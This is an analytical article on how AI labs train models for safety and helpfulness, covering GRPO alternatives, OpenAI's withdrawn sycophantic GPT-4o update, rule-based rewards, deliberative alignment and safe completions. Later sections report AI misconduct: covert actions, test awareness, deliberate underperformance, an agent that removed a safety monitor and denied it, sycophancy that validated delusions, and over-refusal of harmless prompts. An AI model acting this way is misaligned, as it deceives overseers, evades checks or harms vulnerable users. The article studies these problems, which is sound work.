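Without the filter, R1 was less safe than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score on HarmBench, one of the six public benchmarks, to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Copyright can't explain the whole difference between the models, because 28.9% of R1's responses to DeepSeek's own questions about illegal activity were unsafe, compared with 17.3% of V3's. Hiding R1's reasoning raised its HarmBench score from 35 to 58, so some of the unsafe material was in the reasoning.

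The filter made a large difference, but it protects only people who use DeepSeek's own service or one with a similar filter. Anyone can download R1 and run it without a filter. DeepSeek recommends that developers add their own. It also acknowledges that jailbreaks can make R1 give dangerous instructions, and that better reasoning makes those instructions more workable.

R1 and V3 also differ in their SFT data and in how much they reason, so the comparison can't show whether rule-based rewards made R1 less safe. DeepSeek published 21 capability scores for each stage of R1's training, but no safety scores by stage. The public safety comparison couldn't have informed the January 2025 release, because DeepSeek took many of the scores from an independent website in April. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek added details about safety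 in response to Nature's reviewers.

### Qwen replaces GRPO after training collapses

Alibaba's Qwen team switched away from GRPO because some of its training runs collapsed. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that these collapses were often irreversible. Returning to an earlier checkpoint, retuning the settings and changing the training questions did not help. The paper does not give the number of runs that collapsed.

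They trace the problem to how GRPO handles slightly outdated responses. Labs usually generate a large batch of responses, split it into smaller batches and update the model after each one. By the later updates, the model has changed since it wrote the responses. PPO and GRPO correct for this with a ratio for each token:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

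This ratio is the current model's probability for token $t$ of response $i$, divided by the probability under the model that generated the response. It scales the token's effect on training. If the ratio moves too far from 1 in the direction that training is pushing, the algorithm "clips" the token, which then has no effect on that update. Zheng and colleagues argue that a ratio based on a single sampled token adds more noise than it removes, and that the noise builds up over long responses.

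The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same response, so token probabilities could jump. Qwen had been fixing this with Routing Replay, which records the experts the old model used and makes the new model use the same ones when calculating the ratios. This made GRPO work, but required extra memory and communication between GPUs.

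Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) instead calculates one ratio for the whole response, where $|y_i|$ is its number of tokens:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token's ratio is 1.25 and another's is 0.8, they cancel out. GSPO then keeps or clips the response as a whole.

Qwen compared GSPO with GRPO on a model fine-tuned from that 30-billion-parameter base, after carefully tuning GRPO's clipping range and switching on Routing Replay. With the same compute and number of questions, GSPO reached higher training rewards and better scores in mathematics and coding. GSPO also clipped about 100 times as large a share of tokens as GRPO did.

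GSPO trained properly without Routing Replay, while GRPO did not, which is evidence about whether each method can finish a run. But Qwen was already using Routing Replay to fix this problem, and GSPO's advantages over GRPO with the fix were speed and simplicity. The published curves don't show whether GRPO would have caught up with longer training. Zheng and colleagues also cite the success of the latest Qwen3 models, which used GSPO, but this is weak evidence for the algorithm without a matching model trained with GRPO.

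DeepSeek's experience also casts doubt on the claim that GRPO's objective is fundamentally flawed. R1-Zero, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, completed its 10,400 training steps with GRPO. DeepSeek split each large batch into 16 smaller ones. It may also have used other techniques to stabilise training, since it credits one of its researchers with work on this problem. According to a list of recipes on Interconnects, DeepSeek kept a final GRPO stage through V3.2 in December 2025. V4 then switched to MOPD.

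GSPO may have an instability of its own. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) warns that a few extreme tokens can still dominate the ratio for a whole response. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 10 and all the others have a ratio of 1. Then $s_i$ is about 1.0023, which is above Qwen's upper limit of 1.0004. If the response was a good one, GSPO would discard all of it because of that one token.

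Even so, other developers have adopted GSPO. *Thomson* (2026) calls it well suited to mixture-of-experts models and describes using it with responses from models up to five versions out of date.

### MiniMax compares CISPO with its rivals

MiniMax also had trouble with GRPO's clipping, but its problem was that the model did not learn to reason at length. In early experiments for M1, a mixture-of-experts model with 456 billion parameters, it found that GRPO clipped words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders its approach. These words were rare in the base model's output, so a small rise in probability, such as from 1% to 3%, produced a large ratio of new to old probability. MiniMax made 16 updates from each batch of responses, and GRPO clipped these words after the first update.

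MiniMax's alternative, clipped importance sampling policy optimization (CISPO), limits the ratio but keeps the token. If the limit were 2, a token with a ratio of 3 would count with a weight of 2 instead of dropping out. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as accepting some bias in exchange for less noise. GSPO, by contrast, discards far more tokens than GRPO does. Both teams reported faster learning, which suggests that the share of clipped tokens isn't the most important factor.

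MiniMax tested CISPO by training the Qwen2.5-32B base model on a public mathematics dataset and measuring accuracy on AIME 2024. It compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that raises the upper clipping limit. CISPO scored higher than both after the same number of training steps, and matched DAPO's performance in half as many.

This is evidence of speed, and it comes from one benchmark with only 30 questions. MiniMax had found the clipping problem especially severe in M1, but the test model had neither M1's mixture-of-experts architecture nor its unusual attention design. CISPO also borrowed two other techniques from DAPO, so its lead over plain GRPO may not be due to clipping alone, and the comparison with DAPO is more informative.

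A much looser clipping limit might have solved the same problem. For R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set GRPO's clipping parameter to 10, so a token's ratio could rise to 11 before GRPO clipped it. Qwen's upper setting was 0.27. DeepSeek also noticed that a low limit cuts out many tokens and hurts performance, though it warned that a high one can make training unstable. MiniMax does not report a GRPO run with such a loose limit.

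M1's training needed other changes besides CISPO. At first the reward did not grow, because the software that generated responses and the software that trained the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. MiniMax fixed this by using higher numerical precision in the model's output layer. Later, as it raised the maximum response length from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens, the ends of long responses turned into garbled text. Wrong responses were getting longer faster than correct ones, so penalties accumulated near the end. MiniMax changed how it averaged the loss, tightened its limits on updates, and stopped any response in which 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 99%.

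The full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 GPUs, at a rental cost of about $535,000. At that price, a method that halves the number of steps or avoids a collapse late in a run is valuable. MiniMax has kept using CISPO, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes an adapted version for its later models. But MiniMax compared the algorithms only on mathematics, and Qwen only on mathematics and coding, so neither lab's comparison shows whether the new algorithm affected safety.

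## OpenAI ships and withdraws a GPT-4o update trained partly on user ratings

Most of what people ask a chatbot has no answer that a program can check, so labs still need rewards based on someone's judgement. In April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The resulting version of GPT-4o was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained what happened in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and later that week in a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

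Sycophancy means flattery and undue agreement. OpenAI also uses the word for responses that validate a user's doubts, fuel anger or urge impulsive actions. Such responses can be dangerous for someone in distress.

### What changed in training

This was one of a series of updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes separately, combines them in one model and evaluates the result. Training consists of SFT followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The rewards depend on whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

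The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but ratings can also favour agreeable responses. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

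An invented example shows how two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while signals based on user approval give them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has a share $w$ of the total weight, the candid response leads by

$$0.2\,(1-w) - 0.4\,w = 0.2 - 0.6\,w$$

A single change that gives approval a weight of 0.2 leaves the candid response ahead by 0.08. Two such changes raise the weight to 0.4 and put the flattering response ahead by 0.04, so a team that tested each change alone would have seen no problem.

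OpenAI did not publish its actual weights or any experiment that removed one change at a time. Its explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

### The evidence before launch

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence. One was an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and others the old one and compares how the two groups respond.

| Evidence | What it covered | What OpenAI reports about this update |
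|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally looked good, especially on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | No separate results |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it |
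| Expert testing | Conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

None of these tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec already discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance but had not made that work part of its launch process. Its tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress and did not block launches. OpenAI red-teams frontier models and risky new products, but it doesn't say whether it red-teamed this update.

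The expert testers did not explicitly name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and a favourable A/B test against the testers' vague unease. It launched the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it now says was wrong. OpenAI put the metrics ahead of its testers' concerns in this case, although Willison took its reliance on expert testing, which it calls "vibe checks", as more evidence that the whole AI industry runs on vibes.

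A *New York Times* investigation, as summarised by The Decoder, gives a less flattering account of the decision. It reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT, and that a candidate known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone, which was best placed to judge the behaviour in question, reportedly warned against HH.

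### How the fault came to light

OpenAI began rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and did not actively announce it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and many complained that the model had become fawning. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a more serious case in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

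By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions included with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty model was in use for about five days, including the rollout and the rollback.

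The previous version had problems too. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people having "incredible" conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the chatbot had been validating delusions. This further weakens the A/B test as evidence, because the test compared the new model with one that may already have been too agreeable. Even a perfectly accurate comparison could have shown which model was better without showing that either was good enough.

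### Why the A/B test was weak evidence

The A/B test shared a bias with the reward it was meant to check. OpenAI trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it partly by the same kind of ratings, along with preferences and usage. If people give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, training makes the model more agreeable, and this change then appears as an improvement in the test results.

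A larger test would not have helped. Suppose an update makes responses slightly less useful, which lowers approval by 1 point, but also more flattering, which raises it by 3. The test will show a gain of about 2 points, and including ten times as many users will only reduce the margin of error.

A longer test might have helped, but only if it measured the right thing. In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Users who tire of flattery would eventually give lower ratings, but those who come to depend on it might stay satisfied and return more often, so neither satisfaction nor return visits would reveal the harm to them.

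Return visits are also commercially valuable. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency. These are allegations, and OpenAI says it misinterpreted feedback.

Users don't always reward flattery. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions on matters such as investments and charitable giving, in some cases after talking to a chatbot. Some participants got an ordinary chatbot, which already favoured whatever they were inclined to do, and others got one instructed to be more sycophantic. The second group found their chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it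 again, though this last difference was only marginally significant. The experiment did not cover long personal conversations, where flattery may be more welcome, but it shows that a lab can't assume which way user approval is biased and has to measure sycophancy directly.

An A/B test can measure sycophancy. OpenAI's mistake in April was in what it measured, not in comparing models on real users. When it later tested GPT-5, OpenAI took a random sample of responses from an A/B test and measured how many were sycophantic.

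### How much weight an impression deserves

The testers' unease was informative because it was independent of the rewards and ratings. They compared the model's behavior with their understanding of the Model Spec, so they could notice a fault that nobody had written a test for. OpenAI concluded that they had sensed a problem its other evaluations missed.

But the warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was. Any update that changes a model's personality will feel odd to people used to the old one. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and without that number nobody can tell how reliable their doubts are.

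Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten has a serious hidden fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 40% of the good ones. Of 100 updates, they would be uneasy about 8 faulty ones and 36 good ones, so an update that made them uneasy would have about an 18% chance of being faulty, compared with 10% for updates overall. A lab that blocked every such update would block more than four good ones for each faulty one. But an 18% chance would justify spending a few days finding out what was bothering the testers. In April, OpenAI could have asked them for examples and checked how often the old and new models agreed with users who were wrong.

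Experts can also be confidently wrong about AI behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result of their experiment. Of these, 82.3% expected a sycophantic chatbot's advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart, but the advice brought them closer together. The chatbot favoured the user's side but still gave useful information. This is only indirect evidence about vibe checks, since the researchers were predicting an average effect on users, not testing a model by hand. The survey also drew their attention to sycophancy before they answered, which may have influenced their predictions.

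Users' impressions can be unreliable too. When some users complained that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, a reporter ran five informal tests for TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, and the results didn't match the complaints. Five tests are weak evidence, but so are the complaints, since they come from people who chose to speak up.

### Changes to the launch process

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would:

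- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process
- give more weight to expert testing
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The commitment to block launches based on qualitative signals addresses the April mistake most directly, but OpenAI did not say how strong or widespread testers' concerns must be, or who decides. The sycophancy evaluations are a more dependable change because they don't require anyone to overrule good metrics on a hunch. However, they test only for sycophancy, and a future update may have a different fault.

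These changes affect how OpenAI checks a model after training. Experts told Fortune (2025) they saw no easy fix, and the research they cited suggests that fully solving the problem would require bigger changes to how labs develop and train models.

OpenAI has since extended blocking evaluations to an earlier stage, requiring alignment evaluations before broad internal use of the model described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It cited the model's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously as the reasons, not the sycophancy episode.

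### Later measurements of sycophancy

OpenAI did change its training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives these results:

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, main model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

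In early A/B tests, the main model gave sycophantic responses 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paid users than the GPT-4o version then in use. OpenAI has not published a score for the withdrawn update, so there is no public measure of how much worse that update was.

These are large improvements, and the results on real traffic agree with those on fixed prompts. But OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether the method that scored responses in training also scored the tests. If it did, the measurement has a weakness like the one in April, because a model could learn to avoid only the kinds of sycophancy that the scoring method detects. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, including how it handles harmful requests, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new reward.

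In October 2025, with help from more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that responses that fell short of the desired behaviour became 65–80% less common.

The problem remains across the industry. In 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models from September of that year. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, because one-sided advice about a decision is only one kind of sycophancy, but it suggests that progress on one measure may not carry over to another.

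OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes another conflict between tests, which the company faced in August 2026. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses complied with policy, compared with 96.7% for the model it was replacing, a statistically significant difference. Online experiments showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model while promising to monitor it and investigate the discrepancy.

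The case for launching was stronger than in April 2025, because the online experiments checked for harmful responses as well as signs that users were happy. But dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare, so an online experiment can easily miss an increase in them. The card doesn't report how many relevant conversations the experiments included, so readers can't judge how reassuring the online result is. It includes a test for emotional reliance but has no separate section on sycophancy.

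## OpenAI replaces refusal training with safe completions

OpenAI made the GPT-4o update to improve the model's personality and helpfulness. It gave safety as the reason for three other changes, all to how it trains models to handle dangerous requests: rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment in 2024, and safe completions in 2025. It published safety results for all three.

### Rule-based rewards

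*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes two problems with the human ratings OpenAI collected on responses to unsafe requests. Some annotators preferred responses to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The annotators also supplied too few examples of bad refusals. Only a third of the data on harmless prompts included one, so the reward model saw three times as many good refusals as bad ones. Safety labels made up just 1% of the reward model's data, but the model trained on its scores refused every harmless prompt in the test set, while also getting a perfect safety score. The team added bad refusals to the data by hand and trained again.

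Like Constitutional AI, rule-based rewards replace human judgements of harm with a language model's. The difference is in how much the rules leave open. Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's policy into short statements that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgemental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these probabilities feed directly into the reward:

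$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{help}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the probability that statement $i$ is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. The team fitted the weights so that a better response under the policy scores at least 1 point higher than a worse one.

In an invented example, the helpfulness model gives dangerous instructions a score of 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5. Suppose "complies with the request" has a weight of −3 and "refuses" a weight of +1, and the grader is certain in both cases. The total score is then −1.0 for the instructions and 1.5 for the refusal.

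The method needed only 518 human-labelled responses, which the team used to tune the grader's prompts, but it also needs a capable grader. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest 43.8%.

To compare the methods, the team trained three models with PPO and had researchers judge the responses without knowing which model wrote them. It also ran the models on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and scored the responses with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta.

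| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score | Safe responses on WildChat (Llama Guard 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 85.7% |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 98.8% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 95.2% |

Rule-based rewards had the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. But F1 penalizes refusing a harmless request as much as giving a dangerous answer. By this measure, the model with no safety training beat the one trained on human labels, a ranking that a lab worried about misuse should not accept.

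The model trained on human labels was the safest. On the WildChat prompts, the model trained on rule-based rewards gave about four times as many unsafe responses. The results therefore suggest that rule-based rewards strike a better balance between safety and unnecessary refusals, but not that they make a model safer. That balance can be adjusted: with larger weights set by hand, a smaller model trained on rule-based rewards was about as safe as one trained on human labels and refused far fewer harmless requests.

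Better instructions to annotators might also have improved the human-label model. As with Constitutional AI, the strongest argument for switching is that written rules are quicker to correct than human labels.

The method still had one weakness in its first step, which automatically sorts requests by whether the model should comply, refuse briefly, or decline with empathy. Human labellers disagreed with the sorting on 15% of the training prompts it marked as safe to answer.

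### Teaching the model the policy

A model trained with rule-based rewards never sees the policy and has to infer the rules from which responses score well. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the policy's text directly to o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. It puts the relevant part of the safety policy in the model's system prompt and collects the model's reasoning and responses to safety-related requests. A reward model that can also see the policy filters out poor examples.
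3. It removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what remains. To reproduce the reasoning, the model has to learn what the policy contains.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods in a simple cipher and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes it, recognises the trick, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. A model trained only on labelled examples would have to learn from them that encoding a request doesn't change the correct response.

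OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreak resistance, using the StrongREJECT benchmark, and on over-refusal, using XSTest. None of the other models matched o1 on both. This is better evidence than a gain on either test alone, because a model can easily resist jailbreaks by refusing more. OpenAI also says o1 reached the top of the scale on many of its hardest safety tests, which means those tests can no longer show whether a later method is better.

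But o1 differs from the other three in more than its safety training. A model that can reason through a cipher may be harder to trick even if it was never trained on a policy. To measure the effect of the policy text, OpenAI would have to compare o1 with an equally capable reasoning model trained on the same requests without that text.

### Why a yes-or-no decision fails

Deliberative alignment still taught models to decide whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how this goes wrong with two prompts to o3, a successor to o1. Both ask for the same technical details about remotely igniting a material used in fireworks. o3 fully answered the prompt that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which sounds slightly more suspicious.

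The information is equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 had learned to judge the user's apparent intent. This is a particular problem for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses and are common in biology and cybersecurity. A general answer to such a request is safe and useful, but a detailed one could help an attacker. If the only choices are to comply or refuse, a lab must either turn away students and researchers or risk giving attackers what they need.

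OpenAI changed its policy along with its training. The old policy on wrongdoing was based on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions, while the new one is based on whether the response would make harm materially easier, for example by giving step-by-step guidance or troubleshooting. A model may now describe common methods of car theft in broad terms. It should still refuse if the user states a clear intent to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

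### How the reward combines safety and helpfulness

Safe-completion training builds on deliberative alignment. In the SFT stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two reward models score each response, and OpenAI multiplies the scores:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

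The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for minor violations. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

These invented scores for a dual-use request show the effect:

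| Response | $h$ | $s$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with some borderline details | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

OpenAI multiplies the scores, so a seriously unsafe response earns nothing, however helpful it is. Adding them would have given the full answer 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

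Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the policy, but the last row shows that the formula lets extra helpfulness make up for a minor violation. How often this happens depends on how sharply the safety score falls near the limit.

### The comparison with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. Both had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data. The team also compared two released models, o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differ in many ways besides their safety training.

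The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each. One model sorted the prompts by intent, judged whether each response broke OpenAI's policy, and rated the helpfulness of the safe responses from 1 to 4.

| User's intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness, controlled pair | Safety, o3 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Smaller gain |
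| Dual-use | Better | Small gain | 9 points better |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points better |

The improvement on dual-use prompts is the most important result because the method was designed for those prompts. It also appears in the controlled pair, so GPT-5's greater overall ability can't fully explain it.

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is weaker evidence, because the rating scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score, 1, and scores safety advice or useful alternatives higher. OpenAI trained one of the models to offer those things. The gain confirms that the training worked as intended, but not that users with harmful intentions got anything of value.

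On malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues believe the additional failures were probably minor, which fits their severity results. Another model, which was not given OpenAI's policy, rated the harm of each response based on the possible damage and its likelihood. Among unsafe responses, those from the safe-completion models were more often of low or negligible harm, whatever the user's intent.

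The team also tested 620 prompts related to biological risks. In the controlled pair, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Between the released models, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses overall, so its rate of moderate- or high-risk responses fell by more than these shares suggest. It is unclear how much of that drop is due to safe completions, because the controlled pair didn't show a similar difference in safety.

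This is one of the better comparisons that a leading lab has published for a change in safety training, but it tested new example responses, a new reward and possibly a new policy all at once. If the refusal model learned the old policy and the grader applied the new one, part of the difference comes from the change in policy. The comparison also used only one model of each kind, and the error bars don't cover variation between training runs.

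A more serious gap is that the prompts were a sample of ordinary traffic. An attacker could ask for a general explanation and then press for details, or combine several partial answers that are each harmless alone. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers try to move conversations from general discussion to specifics. A model that refuses at once gives them less to work with, so a fair test would also include attackers who adapt over several turns.

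Other researchers are also moving beyond plain refusals, though some have changed less than OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes growing interest in safe responses that do more than refuse, but its own method still distinguishes between answering and refusing, and makes the refusals more constructive.

### Testing deliberative alignment against covert behaviour

Deliberative alignment trains models to follow policies on dangerous requests from users. OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether it could also stop a model from deceiving the people it works for. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

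The team trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The principles prohibit covert actions and strategic deception, and require the models to report any violations and to refuse and alert someone if they can't comply. The team ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, so the models could not succeed just by repeating what they had learned in training.

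| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic chats | Not specified | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The chat test resembles ordinary use, including cases where a model might claim to have finished a task when it hadn't. Deception in this test fell by about half, while covert actions fell by about 97%. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two differently and does not fully understand the gap.

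One possible reason is that the models recognised the covert-action tests. After the training, they more often reasoned that someone might be evaluating them. The researchers edited the models' reasoning and found that this awareness directly affected behaviour. Covert actions became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested, and less common when they added such thoughts.

Greater awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Suppose that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that its behaviour in tests it doesn't recognise did not change. Awareness alone could then explain the result only if the share of tests o3 failed to recognise fell by 97%. But a smaller rise in awareness could explain part of the drop in covert actions, and that part would disappear in real use.

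The effect may also weaken with later training. In a discussion of the study, *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming*, one of the researchers says that after further capabilities training, o4-mini deliberately underperformed in 14 of 600 samples in one environment, compared with none before. The team left a related analysis out of the paper because it had not had time to validate it. The result is tentative, but it matters to any lab that does safety training before its main reinforcement learning.

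### When one company writes the policy and the test

For most of these results, OpenAI wrote the policy, built the grader that enforced it in training, and built the grader that tested the finished model. The test can therefore share the faults of the reward, as with the user ratings behind the GPT-4o update. Even a perfect grader would show only that the model follows the policy, not that the policy prevents harm.

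Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their internal evaluation overlaps with their training signal. On WildChat, rule-based rewards raised the share of safe responses from 69.3% to 96.0% when graded by OpenAI's own rules, but from 85.7% to 95.2%, about a third as much, when graded by Llama Guard 2. The two graders apply different policies, so neither figure is simply correct. Both rank the three training methods in the same order, which suggests that the ranking is sound but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

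To avoid the problem, Yuan and colleagues hid the policy from the model that rated severity and also from outside reviewers, who judged responses to 2,000 prompts. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of responses. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses.

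These reviewers were experienced at knowledge work but not necessarily expert in the subjects where a response could be dangerous. They could tell whether an answer looked harmful, but perhaps not whether a technical detail would save an attacker weeks of work. OpenAI also chose the prompts and trained both models internally, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

Apollo Research's work was more independent. It led the evaluations and had limited access to the models' hidden reasoning, which outside testers rarely get. But it was also a partner in the project, building training environments and sharing datasets with OpenAI. Its paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) concludes that the training greatly reduces covert behaviour but does not eliminate it, and that the results are harder to interpret because the models increasingly recognise tests.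 *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) also covers red-teaming by outsiders, which can find faults in a finished model but can't show which training method caused them.

OpenAI has continued to develop its own tests. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe (2026) presented a set of tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that measures how well models follow the company's Model Spec. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. It acknowledges that each has shortcomings. Monitoring real use helps with test awareness because it doesn't depend on an artificial scenario. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing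 so, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

### The October 2026 Model Spec

A week after that disclosure, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Anthropic's 2026 constitution has a similar aim, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI's document still consists mainly of rules for action, while Anthropic's emphasises character.

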